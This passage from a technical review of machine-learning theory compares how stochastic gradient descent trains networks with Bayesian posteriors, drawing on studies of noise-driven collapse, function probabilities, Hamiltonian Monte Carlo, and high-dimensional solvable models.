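The terms of first order in η cancel, so gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, keeps the difference constant. With finite steps, every batch with a nonzero g shrinks the difference, provided that ηg is not too large. The gradient keeps the product θ₁θ₂ near zero, and the product and the difference are both zero only at the origin. SGD therefore has a mechanism that takes it to the crossing, at least in the participant's example. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that gradient noise moves the parameters systematically along the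 degenerate direction for a broad class of continuous symmetries. This class includes rescaling one parameter up and another down.

All of these drifts depend on noise in the target outputs. If a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD stops at the first such point it reaches and does not move along the line in either landscape. The drifts also come from the finite step size, which a Langevin approximation can easily misrepresent. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) argues that this approximation does not faithfully reproduce SGD at finite learning rates. The paper instead treats each step as ordinary descent on a loss surface that changes with every batch.

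### Noise that pulls SGD toward simpler networks

The sticky line is an invariant set, a set that SGD cannot leave once inside. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) studies two kinds that occur in most networks. (This Chen is not the first author of the paper on the toy model of superposition.) In the first kind, all weights into and out of a neuron are zero, along with its bias. If the neuron's activation function is zero at zero, no example produces a gradient on those weights. In the second kind, two neurons in a layer have identical weights and therefore receive identical updates. In both kinds, the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

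An invariant set could be harmless if runs never came near it. But noise can draw them in. Suppose that a weight is multiplied at random by 1.1 or 0.9 at each step. The average of the two factors is 1, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.99, so after many steps it is almost certainly close to zero. Minibatch noise acts this way near an invariant set because its strength is proportional to the distance from the set. Chen, Kunin and colleagues prove that, for one parameter with an invariant set at zero, the set attracts nearby runs if

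L″(0) + ½ D″(0) > 0,

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to η/b. If the sum is negative, the set does not attract them.

By this condition, the line in Corlouer and Macé's second landscape attracts runs as well as holding them, because at a fixed w₂ the curvature across the line is zero and the noise term is positive. With strong enough noise, the line would attract runs even if it were a low ridge instead of a valley floor.

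Noise can thus hold SGD at a simpler point with a higher loss. Chen, Kunin and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. When the noise has strength ζθ and ζ² exceeds 2μ, every run converges to the maximum. The posterior would move away from this point as n grows, but SGD with a constant learning rate would stay there indefinitely. Lowering the learning rate weakens the noise and lets the run escape.

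This connects λ with the behaviour of real networks, but only indirectly. Chen, Kunin and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and counted the independent neurons in each layer, meaning those neither close to zero nor nearly identical to another neuron. In several layers they found large clusters of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates typically left fewer independent ones. They also trained the networks at a learning rate of 0.1 for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. The training loss had levelled off after 10,000 steps, but networks that spent longer at the high rate ended with fewer independent neurons and higher test accuracy.

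This is the closest evidence from large networks for a drift toward simpler solutions at nearly constant loss. It has two weaknesses as support for singular learning theory. Chen, Kunin and colleagues did not measure λ, and a network with fewer independent neurons does not necessarily have a lower λ. Their theory also predicts that smaller batches have the same effect as a higher learning rate, but they found batch size affected the number of independent neurons in a complicated way.

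Later work uses the same idea but leaves open when collapse happens. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) examines networks in which each weight is a product of several factors. Once all the factors of a weight are zero, SGD leaves them at zero, but the paper calls the dynamics that determine when this happens and which simpler structure results "poorly understood". *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) applies invariant sets to the transient part of training, before a network settles.

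Other evidence suggests that noise has little influence on which solution a network finds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on convolutional networks and transformers that switched from high to low noise partway through training. These networks converged to the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. The experiments used fresh data for every batch, whereas Chen, Kunin and colleagues reused a fixed training set, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

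### Level motion and steps in the loss

The drifts in this section happen at roughly constant loss, whereas most training transitions lower the loss, and this difference matters for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. At equal loss, the posterior moves to lower λ, and so does Langevin dynamics in Larsson's limit. In the toy model of superposition, all eight transitions lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ, so a pull toward lower λ cannot have caused them and would, if anything, have delayed them.

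Level motion could still affect when a run leaves a plateau made of a flat family of minima. Larsson's results extend to connected sets of local minima, so they cover such plateaus when the noise is equal in all directions and the loss is analytic. Minibatch SGD, however, may not move along the plateau at all. For example, at the 5-gon of the toy model, the sixth feature's bias and arrow can vary without changing the loss. In the interior of this family, the outputs that these three parameters affect stay at zero, so no training example produces a gradient on them and SGD leaves them fixed, although Langevin noise would move them randomly. A run that goes on to the 5⁺-gon must therefore have arrived at the edge of the family, where some examples still produce a gradient.

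When the steps do lower the loss, noise seems to change their timing more than their order. Corlouer and colleagues analysed deep linear networks, which learn the components of the function they are trained on one at a time, from largest to smallest, with a plateau before each. They found that the noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it, then falls to zero unless the target outputs are noisy. SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent but took longer over each. They also cite a proof that, in such networks, SGD's noise cannot move a run from a lower-rank solution to a higher-rank one, while Langevin noise has some probability of doing so. Minibatch noise in these networks therefore cannot move a run out of a solution that is too simple, even where the posterior strongly favours a more complex one.

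## Trained networks compared with samples from the posterior

Testing whether training by SGD amounts to drawing a sample from the posterior requires no theory of noise. One can train many networks from different random starting points, draw many networks from the posterior for the same data, and compare the two collections. Two studies from 2020 and 2021 did this for networks that classify images and text. The first found close agreement on a coarse scale, and the second found differences too large to be due to chance.

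### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared functions instead of parameters. They fixed a training set and a test set, usually of 100 examples, and defined a network's function as the labels it gives the test examples. All their tasks had two classes, so with 100 test examples there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

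To estimate how likely SGD is to find a given function, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data at which the network classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each function came up. The Bayesian probability of a function is the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights produces it, given that the network classifies the whole training set correctly. These weights come from nearly the same distribution as the initial weights in training, so the initialisation serves as the prior, as Murfet speculated it might.

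Mingard and colleagues tested fully connected, convolutional and recurrent (LSTM) networks, using handwritten digits (even against odd), pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere. In the main experiment, they collected a million trained networks and a million posterior samples for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 10,000 training digits. The same few tens of functions held 90 per cent of the probability in both collections, and a function's probabilities in the two collections typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior.

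A factor of ten is small across thirty orders of magnitude, but large compared with the differences that decide a Bayesian transition. Odds of ten to one correspond to a free energy difference of only 2.3. In the toy model of superposition, the posterior odds are six to one for the 5-gon over the 6-gon at n = 500, and six to one for the 6-gon over the 5-gon at n = 700. A comparison accurate only to within a factor of ten could not distinguish these two posteriors.

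The agreement on many functions may also come from a few images. Mingard and colleagues found that networks misclassify different test images almost independently, and that a small number of hard images cause most of the errors. Ten hard images, each classified correctly or not, give 1,024 possible functions, so two methods that misclassify each image equally often will agree on the probabilities of all these functions.

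The table gives the probability, under each method, of the functions that both methods found.

| Task | Share of the optimiser's probability | Share of the posterior's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomised | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Radar measurements | 99.8% | 43.1% |

The figures for film reviews come from only 2,200 trained networks, so part of the mismatch there is sampling error. The mismatch for randomised labels is harder to dismiss. SGD found nearly all the functions the posterior favours, but three quarters of its probability was on functions absent from the posterior samples. Its test error was 13.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for the posterior. Agreement also weakened with less data. With 1,000 digits, functions in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40 per cent of the probability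 of the functions found by Adagrad, a variant of SGD.

Mingard and colleagues explain this by volumes in parameter space. The Bayesian probability of a function measures the volume of parameters that produce it, and its probability under SGD measures the volume of starting points from which training reaches it. If the first volume varies over many orders of magnitude, the second is likely to vary with it. Random labels and small training sets make the differences in volume smaller, and then other factors determine where a run ends.

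The optimiser's settings also affect the trained network. With cross-entropy loss and Adam, the test error rose from 1.13 to 2.20 to 2.67 per cent as the batch size went from 32 to 128 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the largest batch size reduced the error to 2.14 per cent. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot explain the increase in error. With squared error, larger batches improved the results. Adam and Adagrad behaved alike, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed. Training with Adam for 64 more epochs after reaching zero training error cut the test error from 2.20 to 1.73 per cent and brought the function probabilities closer to the Bayesian ones.

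### The infinite-width approximation

Almost no randomly drawn network classifies 10,000 digits correctly, so Mingard and colleagues could not sample this posterior directly. They instead used the fact that a network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. Its outputs on any set of inputs then become jointly normal, with covariances that one can calculate from the architecture. For squared error, they could sample the posterior of this process exactly. For cross-entropy, they needed a further approximation, which underestimates the probabilities. They corrected for this with a constant factor of 3.59 for digits but 115,000 for film reviews, so for the reviews only the relative probabilities of the functions are informative.

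The phase transitions that singular learning theory describes cannot occur in this limit. With squared error, the posterior of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process, which has a single peak at every sample size. It therefore cannot divide its weight between two phases or switch from one to the other.

The definition of the Bayesian probability has a similar effect. A network has likelihood one if it classifies all the training examples correctly and zero otherwise. Small changes to the weights of a network that fits usually leave every label unchanged, so the fitting parameters fill a region whose volume does not shrink as the tolerated error goes to zero. By the volume law, λ is then zero throughout the region. The functions differ only in volume, which belongs to the constant term of the free energy. The agreement that Mingard and colleagues found is therefore evidence about the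 constants and does not test the trade-off between loss and λ log n.

Gradient descent could produce posterior samples in very wide networks because these networks behave in some respects like linear models. In a linear model with two weights and one training example that requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, gradient descent on the squared error changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. The posterior for noise-free data fixes the sum at 1 and leaves the difference with its prior distribution, because the sum and the difference are independent under a normal prior of equal width in both directions. If the starting weights are drawn from that prior, the weights gradient descent reaches therefore have exactly the posterior distribution. Alexander Matthews and colleagues proved this for linear regression in 2017.

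This mechanism needs neither minibatch noise nor time to reach equilibrium. That matters because Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs as soon as the network fitted the data, so the long-run distribution of SGD is unlikely to explain their result. The linear picture does not fully explain it either. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent with tiny steps in infinitely wide networks. The functions in those samples accounted for only 65.8 per cent of SGD's probability, so the posterior matched SGD better than this theory did.

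### Random search in place of SGD

For a small enough problem, one can sample the posterior of a finite-width network by brute force. Mingard and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. They chose a target function and used 32 of the 128 possible inputs as training data. They then drew the weights at random ten billion times and kept every network that gave the right answer on all 32. These networks are exact samples from the posterior.

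They repeated this for seven target functions, and each time random search and SGD gave the functions probabilities of similar size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as random search.

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's co-authors, later described training a network as functionally similar to drawing random weights until one finds a network that fits. Whether the experiment supports this depends on how much a factor of two matters. It is negligible on the scale of all possible functions, but if random search found the correct function 40 per cent of the time and SGD found it 80 per cent of the time, random search would find a wrong function three times as often. The paper notes that the effect on average test error can be significant.

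The choice of targets also favours agreement. Mingard and colleagues picked functions that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise ten billion draws would not have yielded enough fitting networks to count. Such functions occupy a large volume of parameter space, and they argue that SGD and the posterior will agree on functions of this kind. Random search provides little evidence about functions that SGD learns easily but random weights almost never produce.

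### Long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) sampled the posteriors of practical network architectures without taking the infinite-width limit. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC); Chen and colleagues' No-U-Turn Sampler is a version of this method. The main network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations over the full data set, and the three chains together took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

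They then compared the averaged predictions of the HMC samples with those of methods that need less compute, including a single network trained by SGD, an average over 50 such networks, and SGLD. Total variation measures the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, from 0 to 1. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top label as HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
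|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| 50 networks trained by SGD | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

Only the row for 50 networks bears on the claim that separate SGD runs end at posterior samples, because a single network is one draw and cannot resemble an average over many. By the measures on ordinary images, the 50 networks come about as close to HMC as SGLD does, although SGLD is designed to sample posteriors. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich made by damaging the CIFAR-10 test images in various ways. On these, the 50 networks are six percentage points more accurate than HMC, and the results varied by less than one point between repetitions. If separate SGD runs ended at posterior samples, their average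 would behave like the HMC average on damaged images too. The claim in its strict form therefore fails for this network, provided that HMC reached the posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues cannot guarantee that their chains sampled the whole posterior. For 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, samples from different chains varied hardly more than samples from one chain, so the chains agreed well on predictions. Their weights agreed less well, and for some parameters the chains were clearly exploring different regions. Part of this disagreement is harmless, since exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. But a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions, so every chain could have missed a region that holds most of the posterior, much as most of Chen and colleagues' chains missed the 6-gon at n = 4,000.

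The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Agreement to within a factor of ten in the probability of a function easily allows the differences that Izmailov and colleagues measured. The priors also differed. Izmailov and colleagues used a normal distribution with variance 1/5 for every weight, whereas Mingard and colleagues took the prior from the initialisation. If the analogy with linear models holds, SGD's end states should resemble the posterior only when the prior matches the distribution of starting weights.

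### Cold posteriors

Another dispute concerned how well the exact posterior predicts. A cold posterior raises both likelihood and prior to a power 1/T with T below 1, which sharpens the distribution. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues argued that Bayesian networks need cold posteriors, and that at T = 1, the exact posterior, they do worse than even a single network trained by SGD. If that were generally true, trained networks could not be ordinary posterior samples, though they might be samples from a colder posterior. This possibility was plausible because, as *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains, SGD noise would act as a temperature if it were constant and equal in all directions.

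Izmailov and colleagues obtained the opposite result with the same types of network. Their exact posterior predicted better than SGD on both images and film reviews, and on film reviews T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and traced most of the effect to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image), as the effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off.

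Augmentation may make a colder posterior reasonable, because the altered copies carry some information that the count of original images leaves out. This makes the sample size in the crossing condition ambiguous. If the copies added as much information as doubling the data, a transition that the formula places at 10,000 images would occur at 5,000 originals. Lowering the temperature did improve HMC's predictions considerably on corrupted images. SGD's advantage there would therefore be expected if it behaved like a colder posterior, but Izmailov and colleagues did not test whether the distribution of SGD's end states matches the posterior at some temperature.

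### End states and transitions

Comparing finished networks at one sample size tests where training ends but not how it got there. Two training runs could pass through the same phases in a different order, or one could skip a phase, and still give the same labels at the end. Different phases can also give the same labels. In the toy model, the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon differ only in their output for one feature, 0 against 1/12, and rounding the outputs to yes-or-no labels, as Mingard and colleagues did, would erase the difference. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's two-moons comparison also looked only at finished networks, so it does not test the path of training either.

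Mingard and colleagues came closest to testing for transitions when they varied the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits. As the set grew, the probability of the most likely functions rose by several orders of magnitude under both methods, and the methods agreed more closely. Their infinite-width posterior had no phase transition to detect, but the same design could reveal one on a task whose posterior is known to switch phase at some sample size n. One would train many networks at sample sizes on either side of n and check whether the most common end state also switches.

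### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Skalse, who argues against singular learning theory, regards the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as a minor problem because he thinks the two behave alike in practice. He objects that even if networks were exact Bayesian learners, the theory would fail to explain why they do well on new data.

In the theory, a solution with low λ is simple. Skalse replies that whether it is also a simple function, the kind that tends to hold on new data, depends on how the model's parameters encode functions. His example is a polynomial in which the coefficient of x⁴ is one parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two parameters, and so on down to the constant term, a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), he argues, the simplest solution by the theory's measure is x⁴, because it leaves the other parameters the most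 freedom, although the constant 1 is the more natural guess.

The example does not quite work. On one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every parameter that fits. Murfet, replying to Skalse, was unsure which of the functions had the lower λ, but he agreed that one could build a model that makes Skalse's point. One such model is f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂³. With varied inputs, λ is 2/3 if the true function is x and 1 if it is the constant 1, because the cube makes the loss very flat around θ₂ = 0. Measured by λ, the sloping line is therefore simpler than the constant. Skalse expects low λ to go with ordinary simplicity in neural networks, but he considers this an assumption that the theory does not supply. He would rather study the map from parameters to functions directly, as he did with Mingard and colleagues.

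Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, answered that λ already takes this map into account, since it depends on the data source, the prior and how parameters determine probability distributions. He added that the theory does cover new data, through the λ/n formula for the error of the Bayesian prediction. He granted that practitioners usually train with SGD and measure a different kind of error, often at sample sizes far from the limit. In his view, the theory currently addresses a different question from the one most people in deep learning ask.

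Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can predict well at all. His claim depends on the limit of large n being appropriate, the theory's technical conditions holding, and Bayesian error being related to the test error of networks trained by SGD. He agreed with Skalse that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do well on natural data.

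Murfet, who defends singular learning theory, told Skalse, its critic, that he probably sees the gap between SGD and the posterior as larger than Skalse does. The HMC results support Murfet. The function counts support Skalse, but only to within about a factor of ten, and mainly for tasks on which the posterior puts far more probability on some functions than on others.

Murfet also said he now values the theory mainly for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in networks, and less for explaining performance on new data. Skalse likewise considers it a good candidate for explaining sudden shifts during training, which he thinks would be hard to study through the map from parameters to functions. For these purposes, the shared phases and Bayesian antecedent hypotheses matter more than the distribution of finished networks.

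## Solvable models in which the posterior's threshold is known

The infinitely wide networks of Mingard and colleagues have no phase transition, so comparing them with SGD could not show whether trained networks switch phase when the posterior does. In other models, one can calculate how many samples the posterior needs to find a hidden structure in the data and compare that with how many gradient training needs. The theory of these models comes from high-dimensional statistics and statistical physics, and takes a different limit from Watanabe's.

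### Letting the dimension grow with the data

Watanabe's theorem applies to a fixed model as the sample size n goes to infinity. In the high-dimensional limit, the number of unknown parameters d also goes to infinity, with n/d held constant.

In this limit, the leading terms of the free energy formula are no longer enough to locate a transition, and one needs the whole free energy. Suppose the unknown is a vector of length 1 with d components, and the loss around it is quadratic in every direction. Then λ is about d/2, so λ log n is about (d/2) log n. But the constant term contains −(d/2) log d, which comes from the prior, because the area of a sphere depends on its dimension. For d = 1,000 and n = 1,500, these two terms are about 3,657 and −3,454. Their sum is 203, no larger than what the rest of the constant can contribute.

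The limit also creates a phase that the earlier definition excludes. The overlap q between a candidate vector and the true one is the scalar product of the two unit vectors. Vectors with q near zero contain no information about the truth, and the loss usually has no minimum there, but they fill almost the whole sphere. At d = 3,000, only about one unit vector in 50 million has an overlap above 0.1 with a given direction. The uninformative vectors' advantage in volume grows exponentially with d, and the informative vectors' advantage in likelihood grows exponentially with n. These advantages can balance when n is proportional to d, so the posterior's thresholds are values of the ratio n/d.

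### The posterior of a single-index model

In a single-index model, the output is y = f(θ·x), possibly with noise, where θ is a hidden vector and the input x is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The learner knows f and has to find θ from n examples.

In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) studied a class of models that includes this one. They proved that if the posterior uses the same prior and the same f that generated the data, the free energy per dimension converges to the minimum of an explicit function of q. The q at the minimum is the overlap between a posterior sample and the truth. If this q jumps as n/d increases, the posterior makes a Bayesian transition. Some models have no jump, such as when the output is the sign of θ·x and each component of θ is either zero or drawn from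 a normal distribution. The error then falls smoothly.

They compared the posterior with generalised approximate message passing (GAMP), an algorithm that repeatedly updates estimates of the parameters and of their uncertainty. GAMP's error also has an exact formula in the high-dimensional limit. The table gives the number of samples per dimension that each needs to recover θ almost perfectly.

| Output | Components of θ | Posterior | GAMP |
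|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of θ·x | +1 or −1 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Whether θ·x is farther than 0.67 from zero | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1.566 |
| Size of θ·x without its sign | normal | 1 | 1.128 |

In the second row, each example gives one yes-or-no answer and there are d unknown signs, so no method can succeed with fewer than d examples. The posterior reaches this limit. In the interval between the two thresholds, which Barbier and colleagues call the hard phase, the data determine θ but GAMP does not find it. They conjecture that no efficient algorithm does better there. They also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on the task in the second row. It learned the rule only approximately, with a considerably larger training set and many more iterations than GAMP.

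One can see how a hard phase arises in a case that Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive by a heuristic argument. The noise in the outputs has variance Δ, n is much larger than d, and the posterior depends on the data only through s = n/(dΔ). For f(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, the posterior's overlap is the q that minimises

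F(q) = −s q³ − q − log(1 − q),

and the free energy is d/2 times F. At q = 0, F is zero. When s reaches about 1.46, a second minimum at q = 0.645 also falls to zero, and the posterior's overlap jumps from 0 to 0.645.

At s = 1.5, the second minimum is at q = 2/3, where F is −0.0125. Between the two minima, F rises to 0.0166 at q = 1/3. With d = 3,000, the informative phase is more than a hundred million times as probable as the uninformative one. But a process that gradually raised its overlap from zero would have to pass through values about 60 billion times less probable than its starting point.

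For small q, F is approximately q²/2 − s q³, so q = 0 remains a local minimum however large s becomes. The ridge gets lower with more data, falling to 0.0027 at s = 3, but it never disappears while n is proportional to d. Unlike the barriers in Kramers's formula, which become harder to cross as n grows, this ridge comes entirely from volume, because the population loss falls steadily as q increases but the number of vectors with overlap q falls faster.

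### One pass of SGD

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, analysed SGD on problems of this kind. Each step uses one new example and then discards it, so the number of steps t equals the number of samples n.

The student in their analysis has the same f as the data source and a unit vector w in place of θ. With squared error, the population loss depends only on the overlap q:

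L(q) = 2 Σ uⱼ² (1 − qʲ) + noise variance.

The numbers uⱼ come from writing f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, each scaled to have variance 1. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which uⱼ is not zero, which is also the lowest power of q in the loss. It is 1 for f(z) = z, z³, the sigmoid and ReLU, 2 for z² and |z|, and 3 for z³ − 3z.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that SGD from a random start needs a number of samples proportional to d when k = 1 and to d log d when k = 2, up to a further logarithmic factor. When k is 3 or more, it needs about d^(k−1). They also proved a lower bound: with far fewer samples, the overlap stays near zero throughout the run. For k of 3 or more, this bound requires a step size small enough that the noise does not overwhelm the signal.

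The cause is the weak gradient at the start. A random unit vector has an overlap of about d^(−1/2) with θ, which is 0.018 at d = 3,000. The average gradient toward θ is proportional to q^(k−1). For k = 3 it is proportional to q², or about 1/3,000 at the start. With step size δ, the overlap changes on average by

(δ/d) · c · q^(k−1)

per step, where c is a constant. Starting from d^(−1/2) with k above 2, the overlap reaches a fixed size after roughly T = (d/δ) · d^((k−2)/2) steps.

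A larger δ shortens the search but amplifies the random part of the gradient. The random changes in q add up to about δ√T/d after T steps. They must stay below the initial overlap of d^(−1/2), so δ can be at most about √(d/T). Substituting this δ into the formula for T and solving gives T = d^(k−1).

Once SGD has a substantial overlap, the remaining descent takes a number of samples proportional to d, whatever the value of k. For k of 2 or more, SGD therefore uses nearly all its data to reach that overlap. In the simulations of Ben Arous and colleagues at d = 3,000, runs from random starts used 300,000 samples for f(z) = z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. For both functions, 1.5 million samples were enough when the runs started at an overlap of 0.5.

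A run that spends millions of steps at low overlap and then descends rapidly looks like a training transition, and its start and end correspond to the posterior's uninformative and informative phases. But for k = 3, the training transition happens at about d² samples, while the Bayesian transition happens at a number of samples proportional to d.

### Using the same example twice

The d^(k−1) sample requirement comes from using one-pass SGD with squared error, and for z³ − 3z a much simpler method avoids it. Without noise, the output z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so one can estimate the direction of θ by averaging the inputs of the examples with outputs above 2, about 2.3 per cent of the total. With ten samples per dimension, this average has an overlap of about 0.75 with θ. At d = 3,000, the method therefore needs 30,000 samples to get past the stage on which SGD uses nearly all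 of its data.

The method works because it transforms the outputs before using them. SGD can do something similar if it uses each example more than once. Suppose it takes two steps in a row on the same example. The first step changes w·x by an amount that depends on y. The second gradient contains the slope of f at the new w·x, so it depends nonlinearly on y and includes a term in y². For f(z) = z³ − 3z, the Hermite expansion of y² contains z² − 1, so the initial signal is proportional to q instead of q².

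*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) cites proofs from 2024 and 2025 that a standard two-layer network can find the hidden directions from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, when the generative exponent is at most two. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the outputs can give. Because ordinary training goes through its data many times, these results describe it better than the one-pass theory does.

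Reusing the data removes the difference in the power of d, but a constant factor can remain. Montanari and Wang study gradient descent on the full training set, with n/d fixed. Their main example is phase retrieval, in which y = z². The output is the same for z and −z, so no transformation of y is correlated with z. An algorithm that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data still finds a better-than-chance estimate above 0.5 samples per dimension, and the posterior needs no more than that.

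Gradient descent needed about 6. Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron with a GeLU activation (a smooth relative of ReLU) in up to 4,000 dimensions, with 60 trials per setting. They counted a run as a success if its overlap reached 0.5. When they started gradient descent from the eigenvector estimate instead of a random vector, it succeeded with about a fifth as much data.

Montanari and Wang explain the threshold through the Hessian of the training loss. Over any fixed number of steps, gradient descent learns only directions that can be found from the gradient, and in phase retrieval there are none. The run then reaches a point where the gradient is small and further progress depends on finding a direction of negative curvature. The Hessian there has an isolated negative eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points partly toward θ, if n/d is above the threshold but not if it is below. Montanari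 and Wang prove when this eigenvalue appears. Their simulations support the hypothesis, which they do not prove, that the run then follows the eigenvector to θ over a number of steps that grows like log d.

Between 0.5 and 6 samples per dimension, the posterior already contains information about θ and an efficient algorithm can extract it, but gradient descent from a random start cannot. This lag bears on the converse claim, that every Bayesian transition shows up in training. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds trivially in these models, because when the posterior uses the true prior and the true f, no method can find θ with fewer samples than the posterior needs. A training run that finds θ therefore always has a Bayesian transition behind it, so the fact that the hypothesis holds here is no evidence that SGD behaves like the posterior.

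Some transitions in the training literature do not depend on the amount of data. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, train a linear network to reproduce a matrix of rank one, with unlimited data. The random initial weights shrink by the factor (1 − ε)^t after t steps of size ε, and eventually an eigenvalue that represents the target separates from the random ones. By their formula, this takes 69 steps for a square matrix with initial scale 1 and ε = 0.01, and 110 steps at initial scale 2. The loss falls smoothly throughout, and a posterior with unlimited data would already be concentrated on the target.

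### Wide shallow networks

A single hidden direction is a poor model of a network that learns many features. Physicists have long studied committee machines, shallow networks with fixed output weights. Recent work treats networks whose number of hidden units K grows in proportion to the input dimension d. Such a network has about Kd weights, so the relevant sample sizes are of order d² instead of d.

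Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, calculated how well a Bayesian student learns a teacher network of the same architecture. They found a discontinuous transition between two phases. In the universal phase, which occurs with less data, the student learns only certain nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error falls slowly as the data increases. In the specialisation phase, the student's units line up with the teacher's, and the error falls faster. They describe the specialised solution as highly predictive but potentially hard for practical algorithms to find. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, studied the same kind of network and found several learning transitions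 as the data increases. They repeat the warning about practical algorithms.

Nguyen and Barbier followed the individual units. The teacher's output is a weighted sum Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), with larger vᵢ for more important units. The posterior recovers unit i only if

(n/d) vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation σ, where ε is the posterior's own prediction error. Units that the posterior has not yet learned act as additional noise for the others. As n grows, the units cross the threshold one at a time, from the most important to the least. Each crossing is a jump in the overlap between the student's unit and the teacher's, and the error drops with it.

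Each unit that the posterior has learned adds an error of order d/n, and each unit that it has not learned adds an error of order vᵢ². If vᵢ is proportional to 1/i, the number of units it can learn grows like √(n/d), so it takes four times as much data to learn twice as many units. The error falls like n^(−1/2) until n is of order K²d, when the posterior has learned every unit, and like 1/n after that.

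To compare this with training, Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on data from a teacher with 100 units and 200 inputs. They reused the same data for 10,000 epochs and rescaled each unit's weights after every epoch. Students about as wide as the number of recoverable units followed the predicted powers of n. Students with all 100 units did worse at small n because they fitted directions that the data could not determine. At the largest n, Adam still missed the least important units, about 5 per cent of the total. Nguyen and Barbier cannot tell whether a hard phase or their choice of learning rate, training time and rescaling caused this.

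These experiments modestly support the claim that training and the posterior go through the same phases in the same order. Any reasonable learner would find the strongest features first, so the order does little to distinguish between theories. The powers of n follow from how many units a learner can recover, and Nguyen and Barbier note that a learner whose threshold is higher than the posterior's by a constant factor would show the same powers. It is a conjecture that Adam behaves this way.

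The prediction for the posterior itself also rests on incomplete evidence. The derivation is heuristic, and Nguyen and Barbier checked it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains that started with the recoverable units set to the teacher's values. The check confirms the predicted overlaps and errors near that solution, but it cannot confirm how many units are recoverable or that the posterior concentrates there. A chain that started at random might have stayed in the uninformative phase, as expected in a hard phase.

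### Learning to copy

The clearest case of agreement is the attention network of Lavie and colleagues. In an attention network, each position in a sequence collects information from the other positions, weighted by a table called the attention pattern. The task is to output the previous token at every position. In language models, a component that does this forms the first half of an induction head, a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text and tends to appear abruptly during training.

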